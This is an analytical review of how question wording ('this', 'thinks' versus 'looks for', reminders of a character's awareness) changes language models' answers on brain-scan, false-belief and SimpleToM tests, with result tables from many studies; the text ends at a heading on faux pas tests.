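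Berent and Sansiveri measured sensitivity with d', counting a "yes" about the living John as a hit. They report that GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-3 on all three kinds of ability and in both styles, and that each difference was statistically significant. GPT-3.5's d' was therefore almost certainly above zero with "this". If it had been zero, GPT-3's would have been negative, meaning that GPT-3 answered "yes" more often about a dead man's brain than a living one's. The researchers also concluded from the pretest that the models could tell the "yes" questions from the "no" questions.

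If GPT-3.5 had answered "no" to everything, as it did on V5, its d' would have been zero. So when the text had described the scan, a bare "this" in the final question was probably not enough to make the model answer "no" every time. The pretest is the best evidence that the missing scan sentence contributed to the zeros, though it used different abilities from the main experiment.

The result is weaker evidence that GPT-3.5 linked "this" to the right ability, because the model could have answered these questions correctly based only on whether John was dead. The sample was also effectively only nine abilities. The researchers asked each question ten times, but at temperature 0 the repeats would have been nearly identical.

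Both models were less sensitive on the cognitive abilities than on the others, and this difference was larger with the V1 style than with V5. Berent and Sansiveri connect the smaller difference on V5 to GPT-3.5's trouble with "this". But the V1 style includes the category label, and in the main experiment the label "thought" lowered scores the most. The label could explain why V1 had the larger difference, whether or not the model had trouble with "this".

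A second pretest, on simple addition, gives more direct evidence of whether GPT-3.5 could follow "this". The first sentence stated that John can add one plus one. Next came a hypothetical in which someone "had him perform this calculation", and the question was whether his answer would be two (or, in the other form, one). To answer correctly, the model has to use the sum from the first sentence. GPT-3.5 got every question right, while GPT-3 was right 52% of the time, about chance.

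"This calculation" is easier to interpret than a bare "this", because the noun specifies the kind of thing being referred to. The sum was also close by, and a model might have used it without treating "this calculation" as a reference to it. Even so, the perfect score is hard to explain if models have a general difficulty with "this".

### How newer models resolve pronouns

More recent studies directly test how well models resolve pronouns. They suggest that models handle some kinds of reference well and others poorly, so asking whether a model can resolve pronouns in general isn't very informative.

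Models can connect a descriptive phrase to something mentioned much earlier. In *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave five open models stories from experiments with people and asked what a later phrase referred to. In their first experiment, two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B, scored at or near the maximum whether the thing referred to had appeared about 6 or about 15 sentences earlier. In V5, the gap is a single sentence.

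But the phrases in these studies often carry information about what they refer to. "The metal furniture", for example, helps a reader find the metal chair from earlier in the story. Such phrases can still be difficult, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was quite low in an experiment that varied how strongly another piece of furniture competed with the right one. "This" carries almost no information about what it refers to. *Do Language Models Use Logophoric Cues?* (2026) found a related pattern with a Mandarin reflexive (a word like "himself"), where models picked up cues tied to particular words more reliably than cues from the wider discourse.

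Newer commercial models still have trouble with "this" and "that" when the words indicate distance. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) describes two people at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. One person says "Eat this plate" or "Eat that plate", and the question is which fruit is left. People almost never chose "all of the above", which makes little sense once a plate is empty. On the English questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 36% to 58% of its answers, depending on the speaker and the word used, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max in 76% to 84%.

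The models were sometimes closer to people. When the reader was the speaker and said "this", OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the most common human answer 72% of the time, compared with 76.5% for people. Adding a possessive, as in "that plate of yours", also helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that models choose "all of the above" as a safe fallback. If they're right, this resembles V5, where an unclear reference may have led a model to give the same answer repeatedly. The parallel is limited, because "this plate" depends on where the speaker is standing, while "this" in V5 depends on the previous sentence.

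The episode reading of V5 requires an unnamed referent, which is another source of difficulty. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) used sentences in which an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and then sends "it" somewhere. "It" can mean the train, which the text never mentions. When the researchers replaced the pronoun with "the" and looked at the next word, Qwen2.5-7B gave "train" and similar words for the combined object an average probability of 0.191, compared with 0.059 for the likelier of the two parts. If the engineer detached the engine instead, the order reversed. So the model had registered the new object. Yet when the three models in the study had to say what "it" meant, they often failed to follow human preferences if the likely referent was unnamed. They also had trouble detecting the ambiguity unless the prompt pointed it out.

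*It Depends* (2025) found that models faced with an ambiguous reference tend either to commit to one interpretation or to cover all the possibilities, and seldom hedge or ask what the user meant. A yes/no question leaves only the first option. A model that commits to the same interpretation of "this" for all 80 traits would give much more uniform answers than a group of people who interpret it in different ways.

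The results of pronoun resolution tests also depend on wording, which makes it harder to use them to explain a wording effect elsewhere. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used pairs like "John infuriated Bill. He..." and "John praised Bill. He..." People are more likely to take "he" to be John in the first and Bill in the second. The researchers asked models about the pronoun in four ways, including a yes/no question and a choice between two options. GPT-4o and two Llama models behaved most like people when asked the yes/no question, but Qwen2.5-32B showed the effect of the verb only when choosing between two options, so the yes/no question alone would have missed it.

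*The Alignment Formula*, a master's thesis (Zgreabăn, 2024), comes closer to the subject of minds by changing the pronouns in false-belief questions. Its stories involved things like a mislabeled jar. The plain question was "What is in the jar?", and a second version asked what the customer thinks is in it. A third added "I" by telling readers to ask themselves what "I, the reader" think is in the jar according to the customer. Zgreabăn tested 79 people and question-answering models based on BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and much smaller than GPT-3.5.

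Zgreabăn found signs that the added words might help people but found no benefit for the models. The human result is hard to interpret, because people's raw accuracy was highest on the plain question (77%, against 50% with "think" and 56% with both "think" and "I"). The plain question also came after the story, while the others came before it, so wording and position changed together, as the pronoun and the scan sentence did between V4 and V5. The "I" in these questions refers to the reader, not to the belief being asked about, so the thesis is weak evidence about the effect of "this" in V5.

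None of these studies tests a "this" that refers to a fact or an event described in the previous sentence, and none reruns the brain-scan questions on a newer model. Current models might do better on V5 than GPT-3.5 did. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) found that training models to reason through mathematics, code and logic also improved their reasoning about pronouns, and GPT-3.5 predates models trained this way. But better pronoun resolution wouldn't necessarily change the answer, because a model that read "this" as John's ability, or as the fact that he has it, could still reasonably say "no".

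## False-belief stories that end in "thinks" or "looks for"

False-belief stories have right answers, so a researcher can check whether a new wording makes a model more accurate or only changes its bias. It is hard to say which of the five wordings of the brain-scan questions produced the best answers, because those questions have no answer key.

The false-belief task comes from research on children. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes a version from the early 1980s in which a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is out. When researchers asked where Maxi would look, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did.

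Researchers often give language models a completion form of the task, which suits base models. The story stops partway through its last sentence, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two locations as the next word.

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote a set of these stories that several later studies reuse. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while David watches or while he is out buying snacks. David comes home and wants the wine. The story has two possible endings, which Trott and colleagues illustrate in their 2026 study with a different example, "John thinks the book is in the..." and "John looks for the book in the...". With either ending, the right word is "garage" if David was out and "fridge" if he watched.

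### The stories and the human answers

The 192 stories come from 12 scenarios, each written in 16 versions. The versions cover every combination of four things: whether the character saw the move, which ending the story has, which location the text mentions first, and which it mentions last. Every story mentions each location twice, so a model that always repeats the location mentioned last gets half of the stories right.

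Shortcuts like this can produce high scores. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a small model that was right 94% of the time when a story mentioned only one color, which it could copy. When the story mentioned two colors, the model was right 28% of the time, well below chance.

In 2026, Trott and colleagues ran the 192 stories on 41 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from five families. They scored each story by the log odds of the original location versus the other, so a positive score favors the original.

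The human answers came from the 2022 study, in which each participant read one story and filled in the last word. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613. Most of the others failed a check on where the object really was at the start and end of the story.

The best of the 41 models was less accurate than people who passed the check questions (74.5% against 82.7%). Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Among all the participants who named one of the two locations, including those who failed the checks, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the best model's. The researchers argue that the 82.7% figure better reflects people who were paying attention, which seems right, since most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location.

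### What the ending changed

To compare models with people, Trott and colleagues turned each model's log odds into a choice of one location and fitted the same kind of regression to the models' and people's choices. The coefficient for the ending is the change in the log odds of choosing the original location when "looks for" replaces "thinks". A negative coefficient means that the original location is more likely to be chosen with "thinks" than with "looks for".

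The coefficient for people was −1.02, which means that if half of a group would choose the original location after "looks for", about 73% would choose it after "thinks". The coefficients for the 41 models ranged from −11.67 to 1.5. Their average was −1.6, but a few extreme values affect it. The median was −1.08, almost the same as for people, and the human coefficient fell at the 49th percentile of the models.

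The choice of verb affected the models' answers about as much as people's. But what the character had seen, which should have settled the answer, affected people's answers much more than any model's. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for the effect of "thinks" on people's answers, but that the statistics captured by these models don't account for how well people track what a character knows.

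The effect of the ending was also stronger in larger models. In a separate test of seven bigger models, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, all seven shifted in the same direction. This suggests that scale alone won't remove wording effects, at least within this range of sizes.

They also checked whether the completion form disadvantaged instruction-tuned models. Replacing it with the question "Where does David think the wine is?" raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

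### How the same word helps and hurts

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 stories to 17 newer open models and reported the results separately for each ending. One example is OLMo 2 13B, which was also the top scorer in the 2026 study by Trott and colleagues. The counts below are calculated from the accuracies Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for this model at the end of its main pre-training, before developers trained it to follow instructions.

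| Ending | Character was away | Character watched | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 45 of 48 right | 9 of 48 right | 54 of 96 (56%) |
| "looks for" | 26 of 48 right | 43 of 48 right | 69 of 96 (72%) |

When the story ended with "thinks", the model usually chose the object's original location, even in stories in which the character watched the object move (39 of 48). This tendency accounts for most of the model's 94% accuracy on "thinks" stories in which the character was away. A researcher who used only those stories might conclude that the model understands false beliefs.

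Signal detection measures separate this habit from the model's skill at telling the stories apart (d'). A hit is choosing the original location when the character was away, and a false alarm is choosing it when the character watched. With "thinks", d' is about 0.65 and the criterion c is −1.21, a strong lean towards the original location. With "looks for", d' is about 1.36 and c is 0.58, a moderate lean the other way. The model was therefore worse at telling the stories apart with "thinks", even though its false-belief score was higher with that ending.

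For OLMo 2 7B, a smaller model in the same family, "thinks" revealed some sensitivity to whether the character was away or watching that "looks for" had hidden, so "looks for" is not the better test in general. With "thinks", the model chose the original location in 27 of the 48 stories in which the character was away and 15 of the 48 in which the character watched. With "looks for", it chose the original location in only 2 of 96 stories, which left almost no room for a difference between the two conditions. Naming the trait had a similar effect for GPT-3.5 in the brain-scan study.

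Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that "thinks" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones in all 17 models. Instruction tuning weakened this effect somewhat, while training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. The result for reasoning training may not apply to how people use reasoning models, because the researchers measured the models' probabilities directly after the story, without letting them reason first.

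### Why "thinks" might point to a false belief

Both research groups suggest that "thinks" hints that the belief is wrong. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes Bo didn't go. Linguists call this an *anti-presupposition*. If writers mostly use "thinks" for doubtful or false beliefs, a model trained on their text could learn the association without tracking who saw what in a story.

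This would also explain why people show the effect. Taking the hint is reasonable when a reader doesn't know what the character saw. But these stories say directly that David watched Marta move the wine, so the hint should count for very little.

The exact wording of the second ending may also contribute. Trott and colleagues describe it as "looks for", but the sample stories in the 2022 study use "goes to get the book from the...". A character can only get a book from a basket if the book is there, so this phrase may itself favor the object's real location. The coefficient measures only the difference between the two endings, not how much each one contributes. In the 2022 study, GPT-3 leaned towards the original location after "thinks" and towards the new one after "goes to get", which is consistent with both phrases having an effect. Testing a neutral third ending and other verbs would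 help. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend adding "believe" and "assume", since their own results rest on two verbs. They also produced similar shifts by altering the model's internal activity directly, which is stronger evidence that the verb matters.

A model may still answer from the facts when a question contains a belief verb. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", but the models were less likely to give it when X was false, apparently because they checked whether X was true instead. Accuracy was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember", 28 points lower after "I believe", and 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". Telling the models not to fact-check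 raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs including "believe" and "think". The model only has to repeat the user's own stated belief, so these results are weak evidence about whether models can work out a character's belief.

### The character who moved the object

If "thinks" works by association, it should also affect answers about a character who can't be wrong. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* by changing the name in the last sentence from David to Marta, who had moved the wine herself and always knew where it was.

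OLMo 2 13B still favored the original location after "Marta thinks". The choice of ending changed the odds by a factor of about nine. The model also favored the original location more strongly when David had been away, although what David saw doesn't affect what Marta believes. The preference after "Marta thinks" is the clearest evidence that the verb can override the facts of the story, since a reader who followed the story would have no reason to expect Marta to be mistaken.

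Rivière and colleagues also tested copies of models saved at different stages of training. Late in pre-training, OLMo 2 13B suddenly became worse at true-belief stories ending in "thinks" and better at false-belief stories ending in "looks for". In both cases, it was choosing the original location more often. Some of the apparent late improvement in understanding false beliefs could therefore be a general shift towards that answer.

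The researchers then asked about plain facts, such as where the object was at the end. OLMo 2 13B did well on questions about locations and about who moved the object. But when asked who had put the object in its original place, it tended to name the character who later moved it. The wording could have caused this error, because one question used "put" and the other "moved".

To check, they rewrote the factual questions as *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ only in the detail under test. The new versions were "The person who put the book in the box was" and "The person who put the book in the basket was". The model still favored the character who had moved the object, so the difference between "put" and "moved" was not the cause. Rivière and colleagues did not rewrite the "thinks" and "looks for" endings this way, and those endings differ in more than the verb.

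### Changing one phrase at a time

A related method starts with a story that models get wrong and changes single phrases to see which change restores the right answer. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to stories about mislabeled containers. In the standard version, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. She presumably believes it contains jam, so the reader should infer that she loves jam. In the altered version, the container is transparent, so Anna can see the ice cream and the answer should change.

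Earlier research found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually kept answering with the label. Pi and colleagues took 14 of these stories, ran each version 20 times and measured how often the models chose the real contents over the label.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
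| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and "recognizes what is inside" | 54% | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and "visualizes what is inside" | not tested | 56% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and "recognizes what it says" | not tested | 27% |

Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no real difference to the models' answers. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped a little, and stating that she recognized the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%.

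The last two rows are controls, which Pi and colleagues ran only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3.5 version they used. "Recognizes what it says" adds about as much text as "recognizes what is inside" but refers to the label. "Visualizes" refers to Anna's mind without saying she identified the ice cream. Both controls helped much less than "recognizes what is inside", so neither the extra length nor the mention of a mental state explains the full gain.

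Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it. The results fit that conclusion, but the successful phrase tells the model that Anna recognized the contents, so it no longer has to work out what she knows. The change from 20% to 90% is only partly an effect of wording, because the phrase also adds information. Comparing "thinks" with "looks for" avoids this problem, since neither tells the reader what the character saw.

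The transparent container also exposes the same weakness in test design as the true-belief stories. If every container is opaque and mislabeled, a model can score perfectly by always choosing the label. Pi and colleagues note that people may find the transparent version hard too, so researchers need to compare models with people before treating a low score as peculiar to language models.

### Newer and larger models

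The evidence on the two endings comes from GPT-3 and from open models with up to about 72 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their developers disclose too little about training. None of the more recent studies below compares "thinks" with "looks for" on a leading model, so we don't know whether the effect persists in those models.

Newer models do solve the standard stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without reasoning all scored perfectly on simple false-belief stories. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container that matched the character's false belief, while GPT-4o was much less consistent.

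But a model that answered as if every belief were false would also get perfect scores on false-belief stories. De Haan and colleagues also wrote altered stories, and nearly every model failed on two of the alterations. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because a flower that isn't inside anything is visible to anyone who enters the room. They argue that the models failed because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. But a model that recognized a familiar kind of story and gave the usual response would give the same answer.

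*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) provides better evidence, because its test includes true beliefs and gives no credit for always answering the same way. In the test, a teammate must name what is in a container, and the model can give up half a point to tell the teammate first. Doing so is worthwhile only if the teammate is wrong. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, and a common error was to tell teammates what they already knew. The most recent models matched people at tracking what others believed, even without reasoning, and the best were nearly perfect when they used reasoning.

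These results make it likely that newer models can tell true beliefs from false ones when a test requires them to act on the difference. They don't show that the choice of verb no longer affects the answers. Running newer models on the 192 stories would test this directly, because the true-belief versions ending in "thinks" are the ones where the older models' habit led to the wrong answer.

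## Asking what a character knows and asking what the character will do

A model that can identify what a character knows may not use that information to predict what the character will do. Gu and colleagues built SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories, to measure how often this happens.

### Three questions about moldy chips

In Gu and colleagues' main example, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips in it at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The mental-state question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold. The behaviour question is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold. They add a *judgment question*, in which they state that Mary paid for the chips and ask whether that was reasonable. The right answers are that she isn't aware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

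All of this depends on nobody being able to see into a closed Pringles can, which the story leaves the reader to infer. Gu and colleagues kept words such as "see", "notice" and "believe" out of the stories because such a word alone might change a model's answer, as "thinks" did for the models in the previous section.

Gu and colleagues had four language models write 3,600 stories about ten kinds of everyday situation, such as buying second-hand goods. Three crowdworkers checked each story, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three accepted. With three questions per story, that made 3,441 questions. They tested 21 models, and the table gives the percentage of right answers for seven of them. Guessing would score 50%.

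| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (a later chat version than the one in the brain-scan study) | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The last three models, which reason at length before they answer, did better than the others on the judgment question. But GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both behaviour and judgment.

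### Are the later questions fair?

The behaviour and judgment questions take more inferences to answer than the mental-state question, so wording alone does not explain the gap between the columns. But difficulty alone should push scores towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and several are far below that. In more than 90% of the stories, GPT-3.5 picked the action of someone who knew the hidden fact. GPT-4o called the character's behaviour unreasonable in about 85% of them. Both models seem to have answered as if the character knew what the reader knows.

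Gu and colleagues treat the judgment question as a step beyond the behaviour question because they think a model has to predict Mary's behaviour before judging it. This is doubtful, since the judgment question states what she did. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, don't suggest that it reasons from one answer to the other either. It got the judgment right and the behaviour wrong in 33% of stories, and the reverse in 17%. If its two answers were independent, its overall scores would give almost exactly these figures (34% and 17%).

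The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous. Paying is sensible for someone who doesn't know about the mold, but buying moldy chips is a bad idea. The full wording makes this worse because it states that Mary paid for the chips "and not" that she reported the moldy ones, then asks for the best description of her behaviour. Mentioning the report suggests that Mary could have made one, which would require her to know about the mold.

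Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, including asking whether Mary's choice was wrong, and no score exceeded 30%. They conclude that the low scores are due mainly to the models, not the phrasing. But all four rewordings they print keep the contrast between paying and reporting, and three use the word "chose" to describe Mary paying, which suggests even more strongly that she knew. A version without the contrast would be a better test.

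In at least one of the examples, the model's answer was marked wrong but is defensible. William has an infected spider bite on his stomach. A coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that expecting enthusiasm was unreasonable "regardless of awareness of the specific issue", because William might have had other reasons to decline.

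Still, people seem to understand the question as intended. Gu and colleagues collected human answers for 50 of the stories and found a much smaller drop in accuracy from the mental-state question to the other two. So ambiguity probably doesn't explain a score of 15%, though 50 stories is a small sample. The crowdworkers who vetted the stories checked the two possible actions but not whether the action was reasonable.

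A more serious problem is that "reasonable" is the right answer to every judgment question, because no main character ever knows the hidden fact. A model that leans strongly towards "not reasonable" will score badly whatever it understands. Gu and colleagues left out informed characters deliberately, because if Mary knew about the mold, a model that considered only the facts would give the same answer as one that considered her knowledge. That is true of any single story, but comparing stories about informed and uninformed characters can reveal a bias. Researchers used this comparison to find that "thinks" was biasing answers to false-belief tests.

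### Putting the model's own answer back in the prompt

Gu and colleagues then kept the questions the same but changed the text around them. In the *reminder* condition, they first asked the model whether Mary was aware of the mold. They copied that question and the model's answer into a new prompt, after the story, and then asked the behaviour or judgment question. The reminder added no facts that the model hadn't already supplied.

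They compared this with a general instruction to consider "the mental state of all the entities involved", and with asking the model to think step by step. They also tried adding a sentence about awareness to each of these, which for the step-by-step prompt was "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of."

| What the prompt adds | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment |
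|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| General instruction | 47.3 | 14.9 | 68.9 | 27.1 |
| General instruction, with awareness sentence | 68.6 | 20.5 | 88.9 | 52.2 |
| Step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Step by step, with awareness sentence | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Reminder | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| Reminder and step by step, with awareness sentence | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

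With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the behaviour question almost perfectly, and its judgment score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's judgment score stayed below chance. GPT-3.5's behaviour score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%, probably because it had usually answered that the character was aware.

The general instruction had almost no effect, and step-by-step reasoning helped only somewhat. One story shows why more reasoning may not be enough. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and answered that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the prompt mentioned awareness, GPT-4o answered that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and would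 probably offer to help carry the toolbox.

Adding the awareness sentence to the step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4o's judgment score from 39.2% to 86.7%. This is the closest thing in the study to a wording effect, because the story and the question stay the same and the sentence adds no facts about either. But the sentence reveals what the question is testing. Every character is also unaware, so a prompt that made a model assume every character is ignorant would raise the scores just as well.

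### Why a reminder might work

A reminder contains a question about awareness and an answer to it, and either could be the part that helps. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked at the two separately in *Jev-ToM*, using Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Most of the improvement on later questions came from the related question, while the effect of including a predicted mental state depended on the task. At least for Jev, bringing up the topic seems to matter more than supplying the answer.

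Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, tested a similar idea on other sets of stories. They suspected that models fail on false-belief questions because the models can't ignore events that the character missed, and that stating the character's ignorance would help. They first inserted the character's name and "does not know that" before each event the character had missed. Accuracy rose substantially on false-belief questions and did not fall on true-belief questions. But the inserted words nearly give away the answer, so the result mainly shows that models can use this information when it is given to them.

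Jeon and Lee then had the models produce the information themselves. They prompted each model to think step by step about what the character knows and does not know, then used a second prompt to get the final answer. In one test, on false-belief questions about conversations that a speaker leaves and later rejoins, GPT-4o scored 52.5% with a plain prompt, 76.8% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 91.5% with the new prompt. Across models and tests, the new prompt improved false-belief scores by an average of 7.3% over earlier prompting methods.

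Unlike SimpleToM, these tests can show whether the prompt just makes models assume ignorance, because they also include characters who know what happened. In a set of stories about moved objects, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.5% on false-belief questions and from 74.6% to 91.8% on all questions. Accuracy on the other questions must therefore have risen even more, which is strong evidence that the model wasn't simply answering "doesn't know" more often.

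### Missing capacity or unused competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) sets out two explanations for the gap. The *capacity-limitation hypothesis* is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from what a character knows to what the character will do. The *latent-competence hypothesis* is that models have the relevant knowledge but don't consistently use it when asked in the ordinary way.

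Saxena and colleagues tested three open models on SimpleToM. The gap between mental-state and behaviour questions was clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 99.4% of the former correctly but only 28.9% of the latter. With a reminder, its behaviour score rose to 63.2%. The researchers also tried brief extra training. Before each test question, they adjusted a small set of added weights on one answered question, and they reset the weights afterwards. This training alone raised the behaviour score to 37.1%, and combining it with the reminder raised the score to 69.7%.

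Scores on the judgment question were harder to improve. The reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 26.2% to 34.0%, and the extra training added nothing. Showing the model one answered behaviour question as an example raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score to 14.0%.

Saxena and colleagues take the gains as support for latent competence, but they point out that the gains don't show that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. A model that has never learned to consider what Mary knows before predicting what she will do would also score higher when the prompt raises that question, because the prompt supplies the missing step.

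An answered example can give away even more, because the right action in SimpleToM is always the one an unsuspecting person would take, and a model could pick up that pattern from a single example. With an example from an unrelated kind of situation, GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 3.1% to 42.2% on judgment. Saxena and colleagues note that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a learned preference for one kind of answer.

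Errors that remain after the reminder don't prove that the model lacks a capacity either, because another prompt might remove them. GPT-4o's judgment score was 42.2% with the reminder alone and 94.7% when Gu and colleagues also prompted it to reason step by step about awareness.

In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives to what the character does. This worked better than prompting. Rules from the larger of these models also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers without any change to its weights. The improvement again fits both hypotheses, since the rules could be new to GPT-4o-mini or could prompt it to use something it had already learned.

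The 99.4% may also overstate what Llama-3.1-8B recognized, because a tendency to answer "no" could produce the same score. That tendency would make nearly all of the model's reminders correct too.

The gap is also much smaller on some other tests. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, Saxena and colleagues' three models scored between 0.8 points lower and 8.5 points higher on identifying attitudes than on questions that required further inference. On SimpleToM, the corresponding gaps were between 21.0 and 71.9 points.

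### Different scores for the same model

Saxena and colleagues used the same stories as Gu and colleagues, and two of the same models, but got very different results.

| Model and prompt | Gu and colleagues: mental state / behaviour / judgment | Saxena and colleagues: mental state / behaviour / judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 88.1 / 38.5 / 54.6 | 99.4 / 28.9 / 26.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminder | – / 59.8 / 27.2 | 99.2 / 63.2 / 34.0 |
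| Qwen-2.5-7B, plain | 76.4 / 25.3 / 23.4 | 83.4 / 50.7 / 74.0 |

Qwen-2.5-7B scores far below chance on judgment in one paper and well above chance in the other. The reminder halved Llama-3.1-8B's judgment score in one paper and raised it in the other.

Gu and colleagues had the model reply with "(A)" or "(B)", while Saxena and colleagues computed the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the prompt and took the more probable one as the model's answer. They added up the log probabilities of the tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so longer options are at a disadvantage. For example, an option of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each gets 0.125, while an option of two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each gets 0.16. "Reasonable" and "Not reasonable" differ in length, as do many of the actions.

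The prompts differ too. Saxena and colleagues' plain prompt lists the choices as "A." and "B." and ends with "Answer:". For the reminder, they copied Gu and colleagues' format, which puts the letters in brackets and tells the model to respond with just one of them. The two papers' results for Llama-3.1-8B differ by 9.6 points on behaviour and 28.4 on judgment with the plain prompt, but by only 3.4 and 6.8 with the reminder. The scoring methods still differed with the reminder, so the format of the plain prompt probably accounts for much of the original disagreement. The models may also have differed slightly, because Gu and colleagues used a "Turbo" version of Llama-3.1-8B.

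The headline result for Llama-3.1-8B, a rise from 28.9% to 63.2%, also combines the effects of the reminder and a change of format. Gu and colleagues, who describe the reminder only as an addition to the prompt, found a rise of 21 points for this model instead of 34.

The gap between Chung and colleagues' results and Gu and colleagues' is even larger for GPT-3.5. The same release of the model answered 55.2% of 891 SimpleToM questions correctly in Chung and colleagues' test, but averaged 24.4% in Gu and colleagues'. A different mix of question types can't explain this, because GPT-3.5 scored no higher than 36.5% on any type in the original study. The subset may contain easier stories, but the prompt is again a likely cause.

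### Models from 2026

Chung and colleagues also tested two newer models on these 891 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 49.7% right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 67.0%. These are overall scores, so they don't show directly whether the gap remains. If the questions were split evenly among the three types and GPT-5.6-Luna did as well as GPT-5 on the mental-state questions, it would have got only about a quarter of the others right. But the two papers' scores for GPT-3.5 differed so much that comparing GPT-5.6-Luna with GPT-5 across them is risky.

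*DialToM* (2026) found a similar gap in 14 models, using dialogues instead of stories. Most models identified speakers' mental states at least 80% of the time, but scored near or below chance when forecasting how the conversation would continue. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged about 83% on the forecasts.

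## Faux pas tests: "did they know?" and "is it more likely that they knew?"

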